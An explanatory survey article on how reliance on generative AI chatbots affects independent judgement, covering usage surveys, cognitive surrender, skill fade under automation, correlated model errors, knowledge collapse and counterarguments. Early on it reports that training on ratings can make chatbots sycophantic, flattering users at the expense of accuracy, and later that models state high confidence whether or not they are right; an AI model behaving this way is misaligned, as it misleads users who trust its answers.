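# Generative AI and independent judgement: over-reliance, confirmation bias and the capacity to check facts

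## What unchecked AI output is, and how people normally judge and check claims

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. The most familiar kind is the chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which answers typed questions. Search engines now also show AI-written summaries alongside links. Many people accept these answers without checking them. Researchers disagree about how this habit affects individual reasoning and a society's ability to find out which claims are true, and about whether it hardens existing beliefs.

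Unchecked output is AI-generated text, image or video that a person accepts, uses or passes on without verifying it. The term applies whether or not the output is correct, so a student who pastes a correct date into an essay without looking it up has used unchecked output. Some checks are more thorough than others. Confirming that a cited article exists takes less work than reading it to see whether it supports the claim, but it also establishes less.

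### Why a false answer looks like a true one

A language model, the program inside a chatbot, generates text one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. They then train it on example answers and on ratings of its replies. This makes it more useful and usually more accurate, but training on ratings can also make it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. To answer a question, the model computes how probable each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

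That loop produces false statements in the same way as true ones. If a user asks for a court ruling on a narrow point and none exists, the most likely continuation may still be a case name, a year and a page number, because that is what follows such requests in the training text. Many current chatbots search the web or work through intermediate steps before they reply. Both reduce errors, but the remaining ones are written as fluently and confidently as everything else. Readers therefore lose clues they would use with a human source, since a person who is guessing tends to hesitate or be vague, and a careless website often looks careless.

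### How many people get information this way

ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Chinese technology outlet DoNews (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report of an OpenAI press briefing. For what people do with chatbots, the broadest recent evidence comes from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a survey in nine countries by a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, sets out the main results as one of the survey's three authors. Earlier figures for weekly use appear in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report. In the six countries with past data, use has about tripled in two years:

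| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used it to get information in the past week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Use it for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

In the 2026 survey, 24% had researched a topic, 20% had asked for advice and 18% had asked factual questions, all of which count as getting information. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports the same growth in an analysis by OpenAI and Harvard researchers of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Information-seeking made up 24% of the conversations, up from 14% a year earlier.

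Many people also meet AI answers without choosing to. Simon reports that 57% saw or used an AI answer in a search engine during the past week. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults in an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey came across such summaries at least sometimes. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Eddy points out that some of that rise may be people noticing the summaries more.

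People use chatbots far more for speed than for accuracy. In Simon's figures, 64% of respondents cited faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and 21% cited more reliable information. Yet 75% of those who asked factual questions trusted the answers. Wanting to save time and already trusting the answers are both reasons not to check them.

Using chatbots for news is still uncommon. The Digital News Report surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, and the Reuters Institute chapter puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main news source. Among the youngest respondents, 17% get news this way, compared with 5% of the oldest. A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is, so they are checking sources with a tool whose own output needs checking.

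It is harder to establish how many people go on to the original source, because the figures are self-reported. In 27 markets, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news story, against 19% from search. That gap mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% do in those markets, so roughly four in nine users say they click through regularly, and they mention wanting to verify the news more often than search users do. The figure is lower for AI answers in search engines. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the institute's 2025 survey, one third said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

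### Critical thinking, confirmation bias and offloading

Critical thinking is the deliberate interpretation, analysis and evaluation of claims, including the decision to withhold judgement. Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also include inference and note that critical thinking involves more than arriving at a correct answer, which a person can copy.

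Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about a new 20 mph speed limit and reads that it cut the city's road deaths by a third. Interpretation means working out what the sentence claims, including which streets and years it covers and whether it counts injuries. Analysis means separating the factual claim that deaths fell by a third from the causal claim that the limit was responsible, because each needs its own support. Evaluation means judging that support by checking where the number comes from and what else changed that year. Inference means drawing the conclusion the evidence supports, perhaps that deaths fell but the cause is uncertain. If the resident cannot find the figures at all, the sound response is suspension of judgement, which means declining to answer because one does not know enough.

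Confirmation bias can enter at any of these points. It is the tendency to seek, favour and remember information that fits what one already believes. For example, a driver who thinks a 20 mph speed limit is pointless searches for "20 mph limit failure" and gets a page of results about failures. The driver attributes a fall in deaths to a mild winter, but would have counted a rise as proof that the limit had failed. Months later, the driver remembers an anecdote about a delayed ambulance but has forgotten the statistics in the same article. None of this requires dishonesty, and to the driver it feels like ordinary reading.

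People have long used tools for cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to an external aid while still directing the task themselves. For example, the resident lets a chatbot add up the casualty figures but decides which years to compare. Offloading can have drawbacks. Bari and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who expected to be able to look up digital information again remembered less of the content and more about where to find it. They also cite the argument that a tool can work as an extension of a person's thinking, in which case offloading does no harm in itself.

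Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and it can occur with or without offloading. Someone who uses a working calculator for long division is offloading but not over-relying. Over-reliance without offloading can occur when someone reasons alone to the right answer, then gives it up because a chatbot contradicts it. This happened to a participant in an experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, after the assistant had given correct advice for four rounds. Shaw and Nave use a stronger term, cognitive surrender, for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

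### How a professional fact-check works

Professional fact-checkers do what a careful reader does informally, but in public and in a fairly fixed order. They first choose a claim that matters and can be checked, which rules out opinions and most predictions. Editors favour claims that are spreading, come from someone powerful or could do harm. The speed-limit claim would qualify if a councillor repeated it during an election campaign.

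The checker then traces the claim to its origin, because people change the wording as they repeat it. The councillor may have taken the sentence from a headline based on a press release in which the council reported that road deaths fell from 12 to 8 in the limit's first year. The checker usually also asks whoever made the claim for their evidence. To trace a photograph, the checker runs a reverse image search for the earliest copy.

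Gathering evidence means checking the records behind the press release and consulting people who can interpret them. Suppose the police data confirm the 12 and the 8, but also show an average of 9 deaths a year over the preceding five years. The fall of a third is then real, but it is measured from an unusually bad year. Compared with the average, deaths fell by one, or about 11%, and a statistician would add that a change of one death could easily be due to chance.

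The checker proposes a verdict based on that evidence, often on a scale from true to false with intermediate ratings such as "misleading" or "missing context". Here "misleading" would fit, because the number is right but gives a wrong impression. An editor reviews the reasoning before publication. The published article links to its evidence so that readers can repeat the check, and the organisation corrects it if new facts turn up. Even a sound check changes little unless it then reaches the people who saw the claim, whether through news outlets, labels on social-media posts, search results or tip lines on messaging apps.

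This procedure is hard to apply to an answer in a private chat. No fact-checker sees the answer, so the user has to check it. There may also be no single origin to trace, because a model can blend many texts into one sentence.

An individual user is one part of a society's fact-checking capacity, meaning all the ways it can verify claims. Individual skill includes knowing how to find an original document and when to compare a number with a baseline. Organisations such as Full Fact in Britain and PolitiFact in the United States add paid staff, editing and a public record of verdicts. Volunteer systems add speed and a larger number of checkers. Wikipedia's editors are the oldest large example. A newer one is Community Notes, in which volunteers on the social network X write and rate corrections attached to posts. A note becomes visible to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each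 other find it helpful. These parts depend on one another, because volunteers need published reporting to cite and individuals need reliable sources to consult.

### How researchers measure judgement

Much of the research on how AI affects thinking relies on asking people about it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers on the harms of digital technology. Only 21 dealt with AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. People can be wrong about whether their thinking has become sharper or duller, so studies that set tasks with known answers are more informative.

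One such task is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to question the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. Since the arithmetic is easy, a wrong answer usually means that the person did not check.

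Bari and colleagues used this item in a seven-question test and caution that such short tasks give only a partial view of critical thinking. Participants who said AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36), but with 22 people, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

Need for cognition is a survey measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Respondents rate how well statements describe them, such as statements about liking complicated problems. Unlike the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures performance, it measures inclination. Researchers use it to study whether people who like thinking are harder to mislead.

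Unaided performance is how well a person does a task after AI help is removed. Bari and colleagues observe that many reported benefits of AI concern assisted work. A student who writes a better essay with a chatbot may not write a better one without it, and finding out requires a test without the chatbot.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a source and how often that source is right. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a well-calibrated user is about 90% confident in its answers. That user may still sensibly follow every answer if the alternative is a coin toss, and will then follow the wrong 10% too. Some over-reliance is therefore compatible with good calibration, and a count of the errors people followed does not by itself prove poor judgement. Jones and colleagues tested calibration directly by varying the assistant's accuracy. Over a series of questions,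 their chatbots argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, and the researchers compared how far participants went along with each.

Discernment is measured over a set of claims, as average belief in the true ones minus average belief in the false ones. Suppose people rate their belief in headlines from 0 to 100, averaging 70 for true headlines and 40 for false ones. Their discernment is 30. If both averages fall by ten points after a lesson on misinformation, discernment is still 30, because people have become equally more sceptical of true and false headlines. If belief in the true headlines had stayed at 70, discernment would have risen to 40. A study that shows people only false claims cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

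### Three views of the effect

The erosion view is that people who let AI do their thinking perform better in the short term but gradually lose the ability and inclination to think for themselves. Žnidarič and colleagues call this an "efficiency-atrophy paradox". A second view is that AI mostly helps, by giving people better information and explanations than they would otherwise have found and freeing their effort for harder questions. A third view is that the effect depends on design and use, so the same chatbot can strengthen people's judgement if they use it to support their own reasoning, or weaken it if they use it as a substitute.

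## The case that generative AI weakens independent judgement

The argument that generative AI weakens independent judgement combines four claims. The first is that AI makes answers so easy to get that people stop working them out. The second is that their skills then fade from lack of use, including the skills they need to supervise AI. The third is that people who consult the same few models make the same mistakes. The fourth is that people who no longer check things for themselves stop adding to the shared knowledge on which the models depend. Different researchers defend different claims, and a reader can accept one without accepting the next.

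### Answers that cost almost nothing

Thinking takes effort, and people avoid effort when they can. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) invoke a "law of least effort" and group chatbots with earlier aids such as shopping lists and calculators. Unlike those aids, a chatbot can give a user who types in a whole question a finished answer, with reasons.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) builds a theory of reasoning around this change. It starts from dual-process theory, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. People usually turn to System 2 only when something about their first answer seems wrong. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that happens outside the brain, in AI, and call the result Tri-System Theory.

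The theory describes several routes from a question to a response. If a landlord raises a rent of £1,000 by 20% and cuts it by 20% a year later, what does the tenant then pay?

| Route | Path | What the tenant does |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Question → System 1 → answer | Feels that "up 20, down 20" cancels out and says £1,000 |
| Deliberation | Question → System 1 → doubt → System 2 → answer | Notices that the cut applies to a larger sum, takes 20% off £1,200 and says £960 |
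| Cognitive offloading | Question → Systems 1 and 2 → AI → Systems 1 and 2 → answer | Notices the same thing, asks a chatbot for 20% of £1,200 and subtracts the £240 |
| Cognitive surrender | Question → System 1, briefly → AI → answer | Glances at the question, asks a chatbot for the new rent and repeats its answer |
| Autopilot | Question → AI → answer | Pastes the landlord's letter into a chatbot unread and sends back the reply |

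The tenant might also combine these routes, either working through the sum before accepting the chatbot's £960 or accepting it and thinking of a justification afterwards. Repeated use may change the tenant's intuitions, so that "up 20, down 20" looks suspicious next time.

If the chatbot is right, offloading, surrender and autopilot all lead to £960, so an observer cannot tell them apart. If it is wrong, the tenant who is offloading is the most likely to notice, because they have some idea of what the answer should look like. Shaw and Nave therefore gave some participants deliberately wrong AI answers, and those who consulted the AI mostly followed these answers. The researchers count each such case as surrender, although a participant who tried to check the answer and failed would look the same.

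They argue that surrender is common because people doubt a fluent, confident answer less, and doubt normally prompts deliberation. They expect surrender to be most likely when people are short of time, know little about the subject or trust AI highly.

Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Where an AI is statistically better than its user, deferring to it may be the best policy. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, go further and say that following AI advice is usually rational. If so, a decline in independent judgement is hard to distinguish from a sensible division of labour. Shaw and Nave worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. A patient who follows a doctor's advice, by contrast, usually knows that the judgement is the doctor's.

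This first claim describes a harm only if people do not spend the effort they save on checking, and if they defer to the AI about as readily where it is weak as where it is strong. The argument is stronger if the harmful effects of deferring appear later, when people no longer connect them with the habit.

### Skills that fade when people only supervise

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reasons for thinking that people cannot always take over from an automatic system when they need to. If they could, surrendering judgement to AI would do little harm. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic systems handled routine control and human operators watched for trouble.

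Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may now be a novice. Similarly, people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

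Monitoring is itself difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The task is also logically awkward, because engineers install an automatic system on the grounds that it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

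Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Users have to approve one action after another and stop paying close attention, and in this way, in the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Office work can change in a similar way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which generative AI moved knowledge workers from producing content to checking it.

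Some industries already treat lack of practice as a hazard. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Nobody sets a similar minimum for people who ask chatbots everyday questions.

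Gan and Gan also show how skill can decline without anyone being careless. In their mathematical model, an organisation uses an automatic checker alongside human reviewers and decides how much practice to pay for. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled people to catch, so practice is worth less while the checker works. In one illustration, the most informative checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3%, and the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When that checker first fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in an organisation that had used the least informative checker. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten of the model's time periods. These numbers follow from assumptions that Gan and Gan chose. Observational evidence from colonoscopy and aviation fits the pattern but does not isolate the cause. The managers in the model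 foresee the loss of skill and accept it because the better checker lowers their expected costs overall, so the model can also support the view that some loss of skill is worth accepting.

The comparison with Bainbridge's operators holds only partly. A chatbot user seldom has to take over within seconds and can usually look something up. But a plant has alarms, while a chatbot's wrong answer about rent looks like a right one. The argument also depends on whether checking AI output provides enough practice by itself. It may not for someone who clicks "approve" all day, but it may for an editor who checks each claim against its source.

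Surrender and loss of skill could also reinforce each other. Choudhuri and colleagues describe this among students as a "cognitive debt cycle". A student who trusts a chatbot uses it routinely, until handing over a problem becomes a reflex. The student then gets less practice, finds unaided work harder and needs the chatbot more. Each decision to delegate can be reasonable, because courses reward finished work and shallow understanding does little harm at first. Supervising the AI may not reveal the problem either. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which people who check AI output can fail to learn whether it is better than their own judgement.

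The evidence for this cycle is a survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand and less critical thinking. Neither seniority nor experience with AI made a significant difference, which counts against the idea that students grow out of the habit. But the answers are self-reported, and a single survey cannot establish whether the AI use or the weaker thinking came first. Students who dislike reflecting may use AI more. Choudhuri and colleagues present the cycle as a possibility.

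Even if AI use and weaker skills do reinforce each other, reliance need not grow without limit. Suppose an extra hour of AI use a week weakens a student's skills enough to cause another half-hour of use. That half-hour causes a further quarter of an hour, and so on, and the total increase settles at two hours a week. Reliance grows without limit only if each extra hour leads to at least one more. A survey taken at one moment cannot measure the size of that effect.

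### Many people, one source of error

An individual who defers to a good model may well be right more often, but a group whose members do so can still do worse. The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting, explains why. It assumes, according to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), that voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and decide independently. Under those conditions, the majority vote of a large group is far more reliable than any one member's judgement.

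If 101 people are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 of them are right about a given question, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right, which is roughly two standard deviations below the average.

Now suppose that all 101 people follow one model that is right 90% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, so the majority is wrong five times as often. The independent voters' mistakes largely cancelled out because they were different, but people who follow the same model all make the same mistakes. Once 51 people follow the model, its answer determines every vote. If 20 follow it and the other 81 still judge for themselves, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

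The group also loses disagreement as a warning sign. About 40 of the independent voters disagree with the rest on a typical question, which gives everyone a reason to look again. If all of them follow the model, no one disagrees even when it is wrong.

Consulting several models helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about five times in 100 million. This rises to about 0.05% of the time with a correlation of 0.2 (where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfect agreement), and about 1.5% with a correlation of 0.5.

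Measurements of real models suggest that such overlap is common but varies widely. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports correlations between the errors of openly available models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time, most of the measured correlations imply that a panel would still be wrong on roughly 4% to 18% of questions, however many models voted, compared with 20% for a single model.

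One reply is that human errors are correlated too, because people read the same newspapers, learn from the same textbooks and share the same misconceptions. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the effect: n voters whose errors have an average correlation of γ count for about as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. With γ at 0.1, the 101 people count for about nine. A majority of nine independent people who are each right 60% of the time is right about 73% of the time, well below the model's 90%. By the same approximation, a correlation of only 0.016 lowers the accuracy of the crowd of 101 to 90%. The 98% figure therefore holds only for a crowd whose errors are independent, and many real crowds would do better by following the model.

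Models also keep improving. Once a model is right more than 98% of the time, it beats even the ideal crowd in this example.

Defenders of the argument can answer that people tend to share errors within a profession, country or political camp, so different groups are wrong about different things and can correct one another, whereas a dominant model spreads one set of errors across all of them. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about systems that combine people's beliefs. Replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. This is a weak guarantee, because learning could still improve on the others. Whether AI makes collective judgement worse depends on how far people's errors already overlapped and how much more accurate the model is than they are.

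### Checking as a public good

Verified information is often a public good, meaning that people can benefit from it without paying for it or using it up. Suppose the resident from the speed-limit example traces the figure for road deaths, finds the five-year average and posts it on a local forum. Neighbours can now use it, and so can a chatbot that searches the forum. If the resident had asked a chatbot privately and got the same correct figure, there would have been nothing to post.

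Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, turn this idea into an economic model. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists risk tolerance, planning horizon and other sources of income as examples of these circumstances. People who make the effort to learn gain both kinds of knowledge, and some of the general knowledge spreads to everyone else. But they consider only their own benefit when deciding how much effort to make, so they make too little even before AI arrives, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes.

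AI that gives good personal advice reduces the private reward for learning still further. People learn less, so they add less to general knowledge. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough, general knowledge in the model eventually disappears, a result that Acemoglu and colleagues call "knowledge collapse". Beyond a certain point, more accurate advice can leave society worse off. Better ways of sharing what people learn raise welfare and make collapse less likely. Based on the model, a policy summary from MIT calls for a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

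Those conclusions depend heavily on how people respond. *Cognitive Commons* stresses that collapse occurs only if effort falls sharply, and that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties may sustain that effort. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model contains identical cohorts with no overlap between generations, and argues that adding an older generation would change the results on stability.

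The argument also assumes that AI draws on verified knowledge without producing any. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) supports this assumption by describing language models as mechanisms that pass on what people have justified, along with any errors in it. That description fits a chatbot that only paraphrases its training text better than it fits a system that searches records, runs calculations and publishes results that others can test. In either case, a private chat adds little to public knowledge unless somebody publishes the results. Professional fact-checkers also produce work that chatbots can use without paying for it, although the fact-checkers' income is a separate matter.

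### Epistemia

The Rome-based computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the psychologist Valerio Capraro and their colleagues think it matters who checks an answer, even if the answer is right. They call the problem "epistemia".

The word "epistemia" comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which defines it as the illusion of knowledge that arises "when surface plausibility replaces verification". In the study, six language models classified 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable, and the researchers compared the results with professional ratings. The models correctly classified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites, but they also did fairly well when given only a site's web address. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the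 homepage. Loru and colleagues infer that the models may rely on associations between words where a human rater would apply standards to evidence.

The test does not fully support that contrast, because a person who knows a newspaper's reputation could also rate it without opening its homepage, and might be right to do so. The models in the study are well behind current ones.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, extend the idea from the models to their users. Search engines returned documents for users to judge, but a chatbot searches, selects and explains in a single reply, so users can feel that they know something without having weighed any evidence. Epistemia is a condition of the whole environment, in which plausible answers are easier to come by than justified beliefs, whereas Shaw and Nave's cognitive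 surrender is something a person does on a particular occasion.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. Describing trust as excessive implies that the source could deserve some trust, and they argue that a language model cannot, because it cannot form, test or revise beliefs. They therefore think the harm persists even when every answer is accurate. They regard web search and other tools as partial remedies that may make unexamined answers more persuasive.

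This is the most ambitious and most disputable part of the erosion view. People reasonably trust a thermometer with a good record, even though it has no beliefs. By the same reasoning, a person could be justified in relying on a model whose accuracy others have tested, without knowing how it reached a particular answer. But that person cannot explain the answer, defend it or notice when it no longer holds. This matters more to a judge or a journalist than to someone converting ounces into grams.

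A harm that would remain even if AI were always right is hard to measure, because counting wrong answers cannot reveal it. Researchers can instead look at how often people say they don't know, since people who still weigh evidence should sometimes reach that conclusion. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this with questions chosen so that the AI's advice was usually wrong, and found that people with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know".

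## The cases that AI mostly helps, and that its effect depends on design and use

When people with an AI adviser say "I don't know" less often, they may be thinking less, or they may have found a source that usually has the answer. Those who believe that AI mostly helps favour the second explanation. They compare a chatbot user with the same person before chatbots, who often guessed, asked a friend or never looked into the question. Those who think the effect depends on design and use accept much of the evidence of harm, but attribute it to particular products and habits.

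### Earlier tools and earlier fears

Few people now think that literacy made anyone less intelligent, though Plato objected that writing would lead people to neglect their memories. The internet revived Plato's worry. *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, reported that people remember less of what they expect to look up again, a finding that became known as the Google effect. Participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Some expected the computer to keep the statements, and others expected it to erase them.

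Another experiment in the study tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. After hard trivia questions, students took longer to name the colour of words such as "Google" than of unrelated words, suggesting that they were thinking of the internet. But Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with 234 participants and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected to details of their design. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, changed the procedure to meet those objections and still did not find the effect. After hard questions, participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the colour of internet words and 825 for the others.

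Neither team repeated the memory experiments, so their results don't show that the Google effect as a whole failed to replicate. Schooler and Storm later reproduced the forgetting, but only among participants who had already learned that saved files would stay available. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. That average is a poor measure of how much people forget, because individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations and the comparisons mixed memory tests with brain measurements and ratings of people's confidence in their own minds.

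Some of this forgetting may be useful. Storm and Stone found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second one better, which suggests that offloading frees capacity for new learning.

Research on other tools is mixed but mostly reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. It also cites a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which declined faster over three years.

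The largest body of evidence concerns older adults. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 people with an average age of about 69. Those who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, about 10 in every 100 users would be. In studies that followed people over time, users' rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower. Both differences remained after adjustments for education, wealth and health.

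However, the studies were observational, and people whose memory is starting to fail may give up their computers. Scientific American raises this possibility and quotes Benge's warning that "correlation is not causation". The studies can also include very little chatbot use. *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, describes research on computers, smartphones and the internet published between 2011 and 2024, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Dementia is a different outcome from a habit of accepting claims unchecked. In addition, most of the participants had learned to read, calculate and argue long before they owned a computer.

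The Google effect is an equally poor guide to generative AI. It concerns memory for facts, and someone who looks up a forgotten fact still has to choose a page, read it and decide whether to believe it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* distinguishes earlier tools, which took over storage and calculation, from generative AI, which can also take over the composition of thought. The paper offers this difference as a hypothesis about why AI might break the pattern of earlier tools, and the evidence for it is still limited. The history of those tools is a reason to doubt confident predictions of decline, but it cannot rule decline out.

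### Deferring to a source that knows more

John Hardwig's "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) is the best-known philosophical defence of relying on other people's knowledge. Most people cannot produce the evidence for most of what they believe about medicine, physics or history, and they could not gather it without years of training. But Hardwig argued that if they have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, they have good reason to believe it themselves. A layperson who insists on working the matter out alone is more likely to be wrong, so deferring can be more rational.

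Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work, so each had to trust colleagues for results they could not check. If people had to hold all the evidence themselves to know something, nobody would know what that paper reported.

The argument applies to AI only if the user has good reason to think the AI is reliable. A patient can ask about a doctor's qualifications, and other doctors may object to bad advice. A chatbot user relies largely on past experience, but a satisfying answer is not evidence of accuracy if nobody checked it. The chatbot's stated confidence may not help either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2024 study in which language models mostly gave confidence levels of 80% to 100%, whether or not they were right.

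An invented example shows how much a user needs to know. Suppose a person working alone answers 60% of questions correctly, while a chatbot answers 97% correctly on widely documented subjects but only 40% on local matters.

| The person's questions | Always uses own judgement | Always defers | Defers only on documented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five is local | 60% right | 86% right | 90% right |
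| Four in five are local | 60% right | 51% right | 67% right |

In the first row, blind deference works well. The person would do slightly better by spotting the local questions, but even without that skill, ignoring the chatbot would be a mistake. In the second row, blindly deferring to the same chatbot is worse than answering without it, and the person can't tell from the answers which situation they are in. They need a rough idea of how good the chatbot is on the kind of question they ask, and Hardwig's argument fails for someone who has no such idea. Independent tests could supply it if they cover the subjects people ask about and users hear about the results.

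### Why more falsehood need not mean more false belief

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, think the widespread fear that AI will spread false beliefs by making convincing fakes almost free to produce is overblown, because demand limits the consumption of misinformation more than supply does. Extra supply matters only if people want more falsehood than they can already find. Misinformation is already plentiful, usually without a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small, very active group of people who distrust institutions and are strongly partisan consumes most of it. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries.

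More convincing fakes would have a similarly limited effect. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misinformation to benefit more. This is because people read far more reliable content. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for every misleading one, a 10% increase in reliable reading adds five articles, and misleading reading would have to rise by 500% to add as many.

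Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). They conclude that the predicted surge in effective AI fakes did not happen, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news and erred mainly by doubting true news. They concede that cheaper production probably helps dishonest publishers more than honest ones, who have reputations to protect. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues also expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. They see greater danger from groups that previously lacked the means to produce propaganda, and from governments that build their preferred narratives into AI.

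Fakes may even increase demand for reliable news. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* describes a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Their trust in news, including that newspaper, fell slightly, but their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5%, and the rate at which subscribers left fell by about a third over five months. These people already read a serious newspaper, so the result may not extend to people who avoid the news.

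Critics doubt that demand for disinformation stays fixed as supply grows. Open Forum's *How AI rots our information* describes an economic model by Joseph Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet in which disinformation, once it spreads, entrenches polarisation. Polarised audiences then look for more disinformation, which makes it more profitable, while the incentive to produce new, accurate information weakens. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports a real case of cheaper production, although more output does not necessarily mean a larger audience.

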